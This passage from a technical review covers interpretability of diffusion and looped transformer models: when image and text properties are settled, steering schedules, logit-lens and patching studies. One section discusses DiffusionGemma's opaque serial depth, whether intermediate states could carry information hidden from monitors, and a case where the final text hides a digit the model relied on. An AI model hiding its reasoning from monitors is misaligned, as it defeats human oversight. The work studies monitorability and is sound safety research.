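| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The layout results cover ten kinds of object, and 25% would be expected by chance. For style, the researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and counted any increase in similarity as a success. The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images.

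Early style edits changed the picture a great deal, but mostly by rearranging its contents. Edits in the middle window changed the style and kept the layout, and final edits changed only small textures. By the middle window, the positions of objects were fixed, but what occupied a position could still change. For example, strengthening a "book" feature in one corner turned a teacup there into a book but didn't move the large book elsewhere in the picture.

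The success rates for style overstate how well the edits worked. A tiny increase was enough to count as a success, so 78% of edits succeeded even in the final window, where the style barely changed. The average gain shows the difference between windows better, since it is about three times as large in the middle window as in the other two.

For layout, the strength of the edit also differed between windows. Tinaz and colleagues used a strength of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, explaining that early edits need to be strong because information can bypass the edited layer. Since the middle edit was ten times weaker than the early one, part of the drop from 80% to 35% could come from the weaker edit. This is less likely because middle-window edits already distorted the picture at that strength, but only a test of several strengths in each window could settle it. The researchers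 did vary the strength for the cartoon style, and no strength produced a consistent cartoon look early in the run. The final window was also only half as long as the others.

Mazur and colleagues report an example that seems to contradict the result for style. Suppressing text features for "watercolour" at the first two of four steps removed the style, while suppressing them at the last two had no effect. But the first two steps of that model cover a wide range of noise levels, including part of what Tinaz and colleagues call the middle. The edits also act on different things. Removing a style from the text stream takes away an instruction that later computation would have used, while adding a style to an image activation works only if the layer already represents style in that form.

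### Readable before it is settled

Tinaz and colleagues also used the features to predict the picture's layout. They labelled each feature with the objects it tends to coincide with, then used the active features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. At the first step, the predicted and actual areas overlapped with a score of about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the network's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the run.

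So a rough layout was readable at the same step where edits could still move objects in 80% of cases. A readout predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. Early prediction isn't surprising here because Tinaz and colleagues used a sampler called DDIM, which in its usual form adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise already determine the whole picture.

This complicates the idea of a *commitment time*, the point in the run by which a given share of a property has been settled. With a deterministic sampler, everything is settled before the first step unless something disturbs the run. A common disturbance is to add noise to a finished picture up to level $t$ and then denoise it again with fresh random draws. The new picture keeps the main features of the original if the noise is light, but may be entirely different if the noise is heavy. Repeating this many times at each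 level shows how likely a property is to survive.

### Narrow ranges of noise

In such tests, some properties of the image become fixed within a small part of the run. *Critical windows* (2024) names these intervals and aims to prove that they exist for a broad family of data distributions. One example is the steep rise in the share of horses that Georgiev and colleagues measured.

The simplest case has two round clusters of data with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a spread of 1. Suppose that noising for a time $t$ shrinks the centres by a factor of $e^{-t}$ while the spread stays at 1. For a noisy point $x$, the log-odds that it came from the first cluster are

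$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = 2e^{-t}\,\mu\cdot x$$

The shrunken centres lie at a distance $s = e^{-t}\lVert\mu\rVert$ from zero. For points from the first cluster, the log-odds have a mean of $2s^2$ and a standard deviation of $2s$. At $s = 0.1$ these are 0.02 and 0.2, so the two clusters remain about equally likely. At $s = 3$ they are 18 and 6, and the choice of cluster is nearly certain. Moving between these two values of $s$ takes $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$ units of time, regardless of the distance between the clusters or the number of dimensions in the data.

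*Blink of an eye* (2025) proves a general version of this result. For a small error tolerance $\epsilon$, the window lies between

$$T_{\text{before}} = \ln\lVert\mu\rVert + \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\text{after}} = \ln\lVert\mu\rVert - \ln\ln\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Subtracting the two times cancels the term $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$, so the distance between the clusters determines when the window occurs but not how long it lasts. Clusters that are further apart separate at higher noise, and therefore earlier in generation. This may explain why generation settles a picture's broad contents before its details, if pictures with different contents lie further apart than pictures that differ only in texture.

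Real images don't form two round clusters, and locating a window in practice takes many runs. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) gives a search procedure for one theoretical family of distributions. The procedure draws samples at successively lower noise levels, calculates a test statistic for each sample, and stops when the median is sufficiently negative. With high probability, it stops between $3w$ below and $2w$ above the critical noise level, where $w$ is the procedure's margin of precision.

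A sudden change inside the network is weaker evidence of such a window. Huang and colleagues found that PixArt's features changed abruptly at the timestep when contours formed, even though their training method penalised differences between neighbouring timesteps. This doesn't show whether the contours were settled at that moment. Testing that would require restarting the run from points before and after it.

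The answer also depends on what varies between the restarted runs. A commitment time measured with fresh noise can be much earlier than one measured by changing the prompt or the network's features. With the prompt "a cat on a couch", nearly every run produces a cat, so the subject would appear settled from the start if only the noise varied. Yet Mazur and colleagues could usually remove the cat by changing text features during the first two steps.

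## Text diffusion: when each property of the text is settled

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the order of the words shows when it produced each one, and no word can influence those before it. A text diffusion model instead makes a prediction for every position at every step, using the words on both sides, so the end of an answer can take shape first and then help determine its beginning.

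Unlike DiffusionGemma, most other models in this section use *masked diffusion*. They start with a mask symbol at every position and replace some of the masks with words at each step. A revealed word normally stays in place, but the network recomputes the activations at its position at every later step, so the model's internal representation of the word can keep changing.

### Masked and revealed positions

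A masked position has no word yet, so its activations mostly concern what might go there. A revealed position has a known word and supplies context for the others. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders on activations from masked and revealed positions. To collect these activations, they masked a random share of the tokens in ordinary text and ran the model once. They did this at six layers of Dream (7 billion parameters) and six of LLaDA (8 billion).

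To test the features, they added one feature's direction to the activations at each of 30 denoising steps and scored how strongly the concept appeared in the text. Neither dictionary was consistently better. In Dream's layer 23, the average gain in the concept score was 0.35 with features from masked positions and 0.26 with features from revealed ones. In layer 27, the gains were 0.29 and 0.33. In Qwen2.5, the ordinary language model Dream was built from, the gains were 0.28 in layer 23 and 0.03 in layer 27.

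Wang and colleagues conclude that steering is often more effective in a diffusion model than in an ordinary one. They tested both over the same range of steering strengths, but they steered Dream, the diffusion model, thirty times at every position. An ordinary model processes each position only once, so steering acts there only once. Some of Dream's advantage may come from this repetition.

They also followed individual positions through the run. For each position, they compared the set $A$ of its most active features at one step with the set $B$ at the next:

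$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A value of 1 means that all the features stayed the same, and 0 means that all of them changed. In the test, Dream revealed one token per step for 128 steps on each of 800 school mathematics problems. It solved 8% of the problems when it revealed positions in random order, and 56% or 59%, depending on the measure of certainty, when it started with the positions where its predictions were most certain.

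When the model revealed words in random order, the features changed little from step to step. In the two more successful orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, and features in deep layers kept changing after the model had revealed the word. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help design better orders. With only three orders to compare, though, the link between these patterns and accuracy is a correlation and could have other causes.

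### Topic, sentiment and style

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured when larger properties of a text are settled. They studied Dream, LLaDA and two 124-million-parameter models, MDLM and SEDD, which share an architecture and training data but differ in training objective. They trained each autoencoder on texts with many different proportions of masked tokens, rather than separating masked from revealed positions.

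They first looked for features that respond differently to two kinds of text: sports and business news for topic, positive and negative film reviews for sentiment, and formal and informal writing for style. Then they generated 5,000 texts with each model, recorded these features at every step, and kept the texts that a classifier confidently assigned to the property in question. Finally, they divided the run into blocks and calculated each block's share of the growth in the features' average activation $\bar h$:

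$$f_b = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; \bar h_{\text{end of } b} - \bar h_{\text{start of } b}\big)}{\sum_{b'} \max\!\big(0,\; \bar h_{\text{end of } b'} - \bar h_{\text{start of } b'}\big)}$$

The commitment time is the point by which a chosen share of this growth has happened. In the deepest MDLM layer studied, topic was half settled by step 22 of 1,024 (2% of the run) and sentiment by step 232 (23%).

The other models don't all follow this order. SEDD resembles MDLM, with 75% of the growth for topic in the first eighth of the run. In LLaDA's deepest layer, sentiment comes first, with about 72% of its growth in the first eighth, compared with 27–35% for topic and style. In Dream, all the growth for the three properties falls in the last quarter, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Dream's origin in an ordinary language model. LLaDA and Dream generated texts of the same length from the same prompts,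 so neither length nor prompts explain the difference between them.

Because these commitment times come from a readout and not from restarted runs, they don't show whether the text could still have turned out differently. The formula also ignores every fall in activation. If a feature rises from 0 to 1, falls to 0 and returns to 1 over three blocks, the formula assigns half of the growth to the first block and half to the third, although nothing from the first rise remained.

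### Reading every layer at every step

To follow individual words, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and every step. They then counted the positions at which its highest-scoring word matched the one in the finished text. The result is a grid with steps along one side and layers along the other. An ordinary logit lens gives only a single row of this grid. For MDLM in runs of 128 steps, the agreement was as follows:

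| Point in the run | Block 0 | Block 5 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.02% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Halfway | 11.3% | 37.9% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Last step | 20.9% | 54.9% | 77.4% | 86.9% |

Agreement rises with both depth and time, so no single layer or step produces the words. Part of the increase over time is trivial, because more words are already visible at later steps, and from block 5 onwards the lens identified more than 80% of the revealed words. At positions that were still masked, agreement in the last block rose from 3.6% to 53.1%, which is better evidence that the model prepares words before revealing them.

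These figures depend on giving the lens the right noise level. MDLM scales and shifts its activations by amounts that depend on this level before producing its output. When Zhou and colleagues left out this adjustment, agreement never exceeded about 8%, so someone using the plain logit lens might wrongly conclude that MDLM's intermediate states contain almost nothing about the final words.

In the two large models, words abruptly become readable with the logit lens, at layer 22 in Dream and layer 26 in LLaDA. However, a linear probe on Dream's layer 8 could already recover the sentiment of half-masked reviews with 95% accuracy.

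The layers where probes are most accurate aren't always the best ones to steer. In MDLM, sentiment probes were slightly more accurate in layers 9 to 11 than in layers 5 to 7, but steering changed the share of positive texts by up to 74 percentage points in the earlier layers and 60 in the later ones. In SEDD, steering had a larger effect in the later layers, with a change of 91 points in layers 8 to 10 and 39 in layers 5 to 7. The two models differ only in their training objective, so a rule about where to steer may not carry over even between models with the same architecture.

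### Dividing a steering budget among the steps

If a property forms during a short part of the run, steering at every step seems wasteful. Zhou and colleagues worked out how much could be gained in an idealised case. Let $\alpha_t$ be the strength of steering at step $t$. The sensitivity $s_t$ is the shift in the property per unit of strength, and $c_t$ determines how much the steering disturbs the model's predictions. They measure this disturbance by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is smallest, at zero, when there is no steering, so for weak steering it grows with the square of the strength. The disturbances of successive steps add up, which gives the problem

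$$\min_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_t c_t\,\alpha_t^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_t s_t\,\alpha_t = E$$

where $E$ is the total shift required. To solve it, introduce a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\alpha_t$ to zero:

$$c_t\,\alpha_t - \mu s_t = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha_t^\star = \mu\,\frac{s_t}{c_t}, \qquad \mu = \frac{E}{\sum_t s_t^2/c_t}$$

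The best steering strength at each step is therefore proportional to that step's sensitivity divided by its cost. With any other schedule, moving some steering from one step to another could achieve the same shift at a lower total cost.

To compare this with uniform steering, give both schedules the same total cost $B$. The best schedule achieves a shift of $E^\star = \sqrt{2B\sum_t s_t^2/c_t}$. The uniform one has strength $\sqrt{2B/\sum_t c_t}$ at every step and achieves $E_{\text{unif}} = \sqrt{2B/\sum_t c_t}\;\sum_t s_t$. The squared ratio of the two is

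$$\left(\frac{E^\star}{E_{\text{unif}}}\right)^2 = \frac{\big(\sum_t s_t^2/c_t\big)\big(\sum_t c_t\big)}{\big(\sum_t s_t\big)^2} = 1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$$

CV is the coefficient of variation of $s_t/c_t$, that is, its standard deviation divided by its mean, with each step weighted by its cost.

For example, suppose a run has eight blocks with equal costs. The first block has 71% of the sensitivity, and the other seven share the remaining 29% equally, with about 4.1% each. The squared gain is then

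$$8 \times \big(0.71^2 + 7 \times 0.0414^2\big) \approx 4.13$$

and the gain is its square root, about 2.03. For the same disturbance, the best schedule shifts the property twice as far as uniform steering does. Put differently, it achieves the same shift for about a quarter of the disturbance. If all eight blocks have the same sensitivity, CV is 0, the gain is 1, and uniform steering is already the best choice.

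The constraint adds up the effects of separate steps, so it leaves out redundancy and other interactions between steps. The sensitivities and costs also describe very weak steering, whereas the experiments used steering strengths up to 20 times the average difference in activation between the two kinds of text.

Nobody can observe $s_t$ and $c_t$ directly, either, so Zhou and colleagues use growth in feature activation as a proxy and make the strength in each block proportional to $f_b$. They reason that a model is most open to influence while it is starting to use a feature, and that pushing further on a stable feature adds little. They call this plausible but say they can't prove it. The 71% in the example is MDLM's share of growth for topic in the first eighth of the run, not a measured sensitivity.

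A schedule based on a poor proxy for sensitivity could do worse than uniform steering. With equal penalties, a schedule achieves a fraction of the best possible shift equal to the cosine of the angle between its strengths and the true sensitivities. In the example, if the true sensitivity is concentrated in the last block and the schedule puts 71% of its strength in the first, the schedule achieves 13% of the best shift, while uniform steering achieves 49%. This could happen if, for example, features rise only as a consequence of something the model settled much earlier.

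### Measured effects of the schedules

Zhou and colleagues compared uniform steering, steering in proportion to feature growth (*adaptive* steering), and constant steering within the shortest window that contains at least 80% of the growth. The third method adapts limited-interval guidance from image models. For each method, they tried 20 strengths and, among those that kept the loss of quality within limits, chose the one that gave the highest classifier confidence that the text had the intended property. The table gives averages for steering one property at a time. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model, and a lower value usually means more natural writing.

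| Model | Confidence, uniform | Confidence, adaptive | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, uniform | Perplexity, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 46.0 | 86.3 | 59.7 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 48.1 | 83.8 | 48.9 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 8.6 | 35.8 | 20.8 |

In MDLM and Dream, adaptive steering gave almost the same control as uniform steering and damaged the text much less. In SEDD, it also improved quality, but confidence was almost nine points lower, so part of the improvement may come from weaker steering. LLaDA's steered texts were often repetitive, which lowers perplexity without making the writing better, so the researchers used fluency ratings from a language model instead. As in SEDD, adaptive steering gave better text but lower confidence. Fluency averaged 2.97 on a scale of 1 to 5, with 84.8% confidence, compared with 2.56 and 95.0% for uniform steering.

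Comparing the methods at equal confidence avoids this problem. Adaptive steering then gave better quality than uniform steering in 82.2% of comparisons and better quality than the window in 71.5%. At equal quality, however, it gave higher confidence than uniform steering in only 46.7% of comparisons. This may be partly because confidence close to 100% leaves little room for either method to win. The results therefore better support the claim that adaptive steering does less damage at a given level of control than the claim that it gives stronger control. Adaptive steering also won or tied in 97.5% of comparisons at equal nominal strength, but this is little evidence about timing, because it reaches that strength only in its peak block and so changes the activations less overall.

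The theory also predicts that, within a model, properties with more concentrated growth should benefit more from adaptive steering. The order of the three properties matched this prediction exactly in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, and partly in Dream. Zhou and colleagues put the probability of a match this good by chance at about 0.007. But they measured quality by perplexity in three models and by fluency in LLaDA. When fluency is used for all four, only LLaDA's order matches exactly. Their measure of concentration for topic in MDLM was also 2.58 in this test, compared with 4.13 in the example above. The lower value would mean a gain of 1.61 instead of 2.03.

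Their schedule is the same for every text from a given model, so it would be called a static regime in medical treatment. *TRACESTEER* (2026) describes a dynamic regime for reducing false statements in diffusion language models. This regime uses predictions from earlier denoising steps to adjust the steering as the text develops.

### How much DiffusionGemma computes between readable states

Reading the text as it develops is also a way to supervise a model. If a language model reasons in words, people or other models can check those words for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. Diffusion could weaken this safeguard, because the model may do a lot of computation before any finished text exists.

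*Opaque serial depth* measures this possibility as the length of the longest chain of computations that must run in sequence without passing through a human-readable state. Computations that run in parallel don't lengthen the chain. An ordinary language model has to reduce its work to a readable token after every run of the network, so its chain can't be longer than one run. If a diffusion model's intermediate states are unreadable, its chain extends over all the denoising steps.

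In a Google DeepMind study, Engels and colleagues calculated upper limits on the depth of DiffusionGemma and of the Gemma 4 model with the corresponding architecture. The limit for Gemma 4 was 21,235. If the states between steps are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's limit was 608,016, or 28.6 times as high. If they are readable, it was 23,571, or 1.1 times as high. The 608,016 figure assumes a run of the maximum length, and the usual depth would be about a third of that.

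Interpreting the model therefore depends on whether people can read what each step passes to the next. The canvas consists of ordinary tokens, but the self-conditioning matrix of averaged word vectors is harder to read, because it could in principle carry information in small differences among the probabilities of thousands of unlikely words.

To test this, Engels and colleagues left the probabilities of the most likely words at each position unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. This removed any information about which of the other words were more likely. They did this at every step and tested the model on programming, mathematics and science questions. Keeping the probabilities of only the top 8 words preserved the model's performance, as did keeping only probabilities above 0.03.

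So the model doesn't need the long tail of improbable words for these benchmarks. But the restricted state still includes exact probabilities, so it can carry more information than a short list of words. The discarded information may also matter on particular problems that an average over benchmarks hides.

To find out what the remaining words were, Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 user prompts and compared the intermediate words with the finished text. They counted an intermediate word as explained if it matched a word within ten positions in the finished text, or was among the 50 nearest neighbours of such a word in the model's vocabulary. With the 0.03 threshold, these criteria explained more than 85% of the words even at the first steps. Keeping the top 8 words instead left many more unexplained, especially late in the run, when the model assigns nearly all the probability to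 one word and the other seven are close to arbitrary.

The criterion is loose. It compares each intermediate word with up to 21 words of the finished text and 50 neighbours of each of those words, so more than a thousand vocabulary entries could count as a match. Common words will often match by chance. Making the same comparison with an unrelated finished text would show how often this happens.

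Engels and colleagues also tested monitoring directly. In most tests, they changed the prompt, for instance by adding a hint to an exam question, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the model's written reasoning and answer that the change had influenced the model. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor on the six datasets that allowed a comparison. The other six didn't allow one because a model responded too little to the change or, in one case, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

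DiffusionGemma achieved this with shorter reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder. But its answers extended over many canvases, which it produces one after another like an ordinary language model. Reasoning within a single canvas may be harder to monitor. Engels and colleagues also warn that the results could depend on how this model was built and trained. For example, its self-conditioning matrix keeps the carried information close to word vectors, which might not be true of a later model.

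### Case studies of single canvases

In several examples, the model filled in text in an order that left-to-right generation doesn't allow. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted the length of its answer after one step. It assigned a probability of almost 100% to the padding token, which fills unused space, at positions beyond 55, although most of the words were still uncertain. The final answer had 50 tokens. The expected length is $\sum_i (1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of padding at position $i$. After three steps, this estimate was nearly perfect for answers with different numbers of sentences.

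In another prompt, Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to give the answer before the reasoning. Early on, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it completed the reasoning further down the canvas, and the answer changed to 8. (Counting 400 itself would give 9.) An ordinary model would have had to fix its answer before writing the reasoning. Such corrections sometimes fail because an early answer becomes fixed before the reasoning is complete. The model also tended to write the main logic of a program before the variables and comments that come earlier in the code.

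Sometimes the model assigns probability to a word at several neighbouring positions before its place is settled. Engels and colleagues call this *token smearing*. When the model wrote a function to check brackets, it assigned probability to the word "bracket" across much of the description at the top. In *sequence smearing*, whole stretches of text overlap. At one step in the square-number example, the canvas was a roughly equal mixture of two versions, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. The text after the answer was the same in both but shifted by one position. They found smearing only where the spacing was uncertain, and they found no convincing case in which the model held two texts with different meanings.

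The most important example for monitoring is *intermediate-context reasoning*. The model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, while writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes did this by writing the 3, filling in the later numbers, and then replacing the 3 with "Gold". Someone who saw only the finished text would miss the digit that the later numbers seem to depend on.

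### From readable states to causes

Even a complete record of readable states doesn't reveal the algorithm that produced them. A canvas has 256 positions, and each can draw on all 256 at the previous step, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible links between two consecutive steps. The record shows which words changed and when, but not which of these links mattered.

The "Gold" example has at least two explanations. The later numbers may have depended on the 3 on the canvas, as Engels and colleagues suggest. Or the network may have computed them internally within a step, and the 3 may have been a by-product. A researcher could replace the 3 with another digit at the step where it appears and see whether the later numbers change. The self-conditioning matrix would need the same change, since it also contains the 3. Researchers could also resample from intermediate steps, as they do with written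 reasoning, to see which parts of the canvas are already settled.

Engels and colleagues list activation patching across denoising steps as an open problem for DiffusionGemma. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) did this on LLaDA in *TimeROME-DLM*. They used three runs for each fact: a normal one, one with noise added to the subject's name at every step, and a noisy one with the normal activations restored at one layer and one step. The model then continued by itself, so the test measured the total effect on its predictions at later steps. Restoring the activations helped most in layers 8 to 19 and at the second and third of eight steps, on average over eight facts about fictitious authors.

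Yao and colleagues used the result to make the model forget facts. Their edit detects a stored subject in the activations and shifts the activations towards the answer "I don't know." Applying the edit at every step lowered the log-probability of the facts to be forgotten by 83 nats, where a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. Applying it at a single early step lowered it by 32 nats. Their explanation is that the model can fill in the answer at any step, so a single edit misses answers filled in at other steps.

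One step out of eight thus produced 39% of the full effect. This fits the finding that early steps matter more than others, but diminishing returns from repeated edits could produce the same figure. The sustained edit was also far from selective, lowering the log-probability of facts the model was supposed to keep by 54 nats. At a gentler setting, the log-probability of the facts to be forgotten fell by 1.9 nats and that of the facts to be kept by 1.6, so the edit did less harm but hardly distinguished between them.

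The location of facts within the network is less clear than their timing in this test. Yao and colleagues found the main effect when restoring the residual stream, and only small effects when restoring attention or feed-forward blocks alone. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports two sites in each of four models, including Dream. One is at the last word of the subject, in early to middle layers, and depends mainly on feed-forward blocks. The other is at the answer position, in upper layers, and depends mainly on attention. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because restoring the residual stream also restores everything earlier blocks have added to it. A large effect there could therefore come from a fact that feed-forward blocks added several layers earlier.

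## Looped transformers: what each pass computes

Training usually scores only the final answer of a looped transformer, so the computation can be divided among the passes in any way that produces that answer. In a diffusion model, by contrast, every step has the same basic function of removing noise.

Suppose a prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asks which node comes four links after node 3. If the cycle runs 3, 11, 6, 2, 9, the answer is 9. A looped model could repeat a single operation, following one link on every pass. It could also perform a different operation on each pass, for instance collecting the relevant links first and following them later. Or eight passes through four layers could work like an ordinary 32-layer network, with no special role for the boundaries between passes. Averaging over passes describes a repeated operation well, but would obscure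 the differences if the operation changed from pass to pass.

### Following links around a cycle

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on this task. Their main looped model runs a block of four layers eight times and has 3.2 million parameters. They compared it with an ordinary 32-layer network, which has separate weights for each layer and 25.7 million parameters in total. Both models apply 32 layers to every prompt, and neither received any training signal about the intermediate nodes.

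The looped model solved the task in all five training runs at the learning rate chosen for it, while the ordinary network solved it in none. But the ordinary network succeeded in four of five runs at about a third of that rate, so it can represent a solution. The looped model also had a learned signal for each pass and started from different weights than the ordinary network, so weight sharing may not explain the whole difference.

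To see how the models reach their answers, the researchers trained a linear probe for every layer and every node on the walk. The probes read the residual stream just before the answer. A node counted as readable once its probe beat a control probe, trained on shuffled labels, by 0.5 in accuracy. The table shows the first layer where each node was readable on walks of four links, in one training run per model. The looped model's layer numbers continue from one pass to the next, so layer 7 is in the second pass.

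| Model | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, lower learning rate | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, with extra training signals at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The looped model's walk extends over four passes. In the ordinary network that solves the same task, a linear probe can read nothing beyond the start node for 25 layers, and then the whole walk appears within five layers. The two models therefore don't produce the walk in the same way, at least in what the probe can read. The ordinary network could hold the early nodes in some other form.

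Sesodia and colleagues also varied the number of passes, using walks of eight links. With 16 passes through a two-layer block, two of the three runs they examined followed about one link per pass and finished by pass 12, and no further node appeared in the remaining passes. With eight passes, the model took about two passes to follow the first link and later followed two links in a single pass. With four passes, it had to follow several links in each.

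They conclude that the rate adapts to the number of passes. But the models with fewer passes also had deeper blocks, so all three applied 32 layers in total and finished the walk after roughly 24 to 32 of them. The number of links per layer changed much less than the number per pass. Varying the number of passes while keeping the block size fixed would show which of the two rates the model adjusts.

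A model can also answer correctly without a readable walk. The third run with 16 passes answered 99% of the eight-link questions correctly, although the second to seventh nodes never became readable.

To test whether the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues patched in activations from a donor prompt with the same cycle but a different start node. They patched the position before the answer and the answer's first digit, then let the remaining passes run. In two of three runs of the eight-pass model, patching after the second pass or later made the model give the donor's answer every time. In the third run, the patch had this effect only after the sixth pass or later. The patched states thus determine which walk the model completes.

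A stricter test used a donor with a different cycle. If the patched state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along its own links. In four of five runs, the model produced the predicted node no more often than chance, and in the best run it did so in at most 19% of cases. So the state seems to hold more than the current node, or to hold it in a form that depends on the donor's cycle.

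### Changing what a frozen block does

The number of links followed per pass can also vary within one run. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained models with a two-layer block to follow links among ten nodes. Again, only the final answer counted in training. They recorded the model's most common prediction after each pass across 5,120 test cases with walks of eight links.

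Of twelve models with eight passes, five advanced one node per pass. Two others advanced two nodes per pass until they reached the answer, then stayed there. One model with six passes advanced 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 nodes on its second to sixth passes. These figures describe the most common prediction, and the models may have moved differently on individual prompts.

Since the weights are the same on every pass, the difference has to come from the state that enters the block. Wu and colleagues tested this on the six-pass model just mentioned. After the sixth pass, when the model should have reached the answer $u$, they froze its weights and inserted a trained map $M$ before one extra pass:

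$$h_7 = F(M(h_6)), \qquad M(h) = h(D + AB) + b$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix, $AB$ is a matrix of rank 48 and $b$ is a constant vector. They trained one such map to make the extra pass produce the node one link after $u$, and another to make it produce the node two links after $u$. On graphs that were not used to train the model or the maps, the first map raised the share of one-link moves from 48.2% to 99.6%. With the second map, the same frozen block moved two links in 98.2% of cases.

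The map acts on each token separately, so the frozen block has to combine the current node with a link stored at another token. A control experiment supports this. When the researchers applied maps on two successive passes but read the answer after the second map without running the block again, accuracy was only 0.7%.

The maps work less well when applied repeatedly. The next table gives the accuracy when the researchers applied the same map before every extra pass.

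| Extra passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link per pass | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Two links per pass | 98.0% | 68.1% | 23.4% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

By the eighth extra pass, accuracy is about the same as guessing among ten nodes. Each map was trained only on states after the sixth pass, and a steered pass produces states unlike those. Training maps for repeated use helped, but accuracy dropped beyond the number of passes used in training. In a separate set of eight-node models, maps trained on 16 passes were right 97.4% of the time on passes 9 to 16 and 35.1% on passes 17 to 32.

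To test whether a map teaches the block a new operation or selects one it has already learned, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models with identical starting weights and prompts. In each pair, one model learned from its final answer alone, and the other also had to predict the next node on the walk after every pass. They fitted the same kinds of map to both. One-link maps reached 100% in the models with step-by-step training and 66.5% in the others, while two-link maps reached 13.2% in the models with step-by-step training and 50.5% in the others.

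The results for repeated maps support the same conclusion. In three of the six-pass models, which normally moved two nodes at a time, applying the two-link map twice was right in 85% to 98% of cases, but applying the one-link map twice was right in only 18% to 23%. Training thus limits which operations the entering state can select, at least through maps of this form. Another kind of edit might make other operations available.

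### Where the heads look

An attention head's output is $z = \alpha V$, where the *attention pattern* $\alpha$ determines how much the head reads from each token and the values $V$ are what it reads. Wu and colleagues separated the two by patching between prompts with different graphs.

Suppose the receiving run is at node A, and its graph contains the links A→B and C→E. The donor run is at node C, and its graph contains C→D. Patching only the head's attention pattern from the donor should make the receiving run look up C in its own graph and find E. Patching the head's whole output should transfer the donor's answer, D. In three small models, the pattern patch gave E in 77.8% of cases and the output patch gave D in 80.9%.

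The researchers then ran the same prompt with the one-link map and with the two-link map, and swapped the second layer's attention patterns between the runs. Patterns from the two-link run raised the share of two-link answers in the one-link run from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-link answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The entering state therefore exerts much of its control over a pass through which positions the heads attend to. The researchers chose these three models because the models moved by both one and two nodes, so the averages may not hold for others.

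The researchers repeated the patching on Ouro, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters. Each prompt described ten people passing a letter around, followed by a question about who has it after eight transfers. They first fine-tuned Ouro on up to four transfers, using four passes. Then they froze it and used examples with up to eight transfers to train a map, which they applied before the second, third and fourth passes. Ouro answered 251 of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly with the map and none without it.

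Patching the attention patterns of just 16 heads on the fourth pass, from the steered run into the unsteered one, gave 248 correct answers. But by then the steered run had completed three passes, two of them with the map, so its patterns may already have pointed to the right person's name. The result shows that these heads deliver the answer through their attention patterns, but not that the unsteered run can follow eight transfers once it has better patterns.

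As a control, the researchers took the patterns that the same heads produced on the second pass of the steered run and inserted them on the fourth. The model gave no correct answers, even though the heads, weights and prompt were the same. Pooling the heads' patterns by averaging them over all four passes would therefore mix the pattern that works with others that don't.

### Before and after a token is used

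A token's state can change in a way that matters even while its meaning stays the same. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied walks on which every link has its own label. The input gives a starting entity and a list of relations, which the model has to apply in order. In one of their two designs, MR-Loop, the number of passes equals the length of the input, and the input re-enters on every pass. The current entity is held at a marker placed after the last relation. On pass $k$, this marker attends to relation $k$, and the model applies that relation to the entity.

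Liang and colleagues call the state of relation $k$ *live* on the pass that uses it and *consumed* two passes later. They tested the difference on inputs of 20 tokens, although the model had trained on inputs of at most 12. On pass 14, they replaced the live state of relation 14 with its consumed state, recorded from pass 16 of the same run. The share of correct hops fell from 93.8% to 9.4%, because the model skipped relation 14 and used relation 15 instead. Adding a single direction at each patched site brought accuracy back to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%.

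To find this direction, the researchers subtracted each relation's consumed state from its live state, averaged the differences over 64 walks and relations 5 to 11, and rescaled the average to the typical length of a difference. Relation 14 wasn't part of this average, so the direction carries over to later positions, although they tested it on the same walks.

The averaging works because it lines up each relation's states by when the model uses them. Averaging over all the passes instead would lose the distinction. Let $h_k^{(t)}$ be the state of relation $k$ on pass $t$, and compare every pass with the one two passes later:

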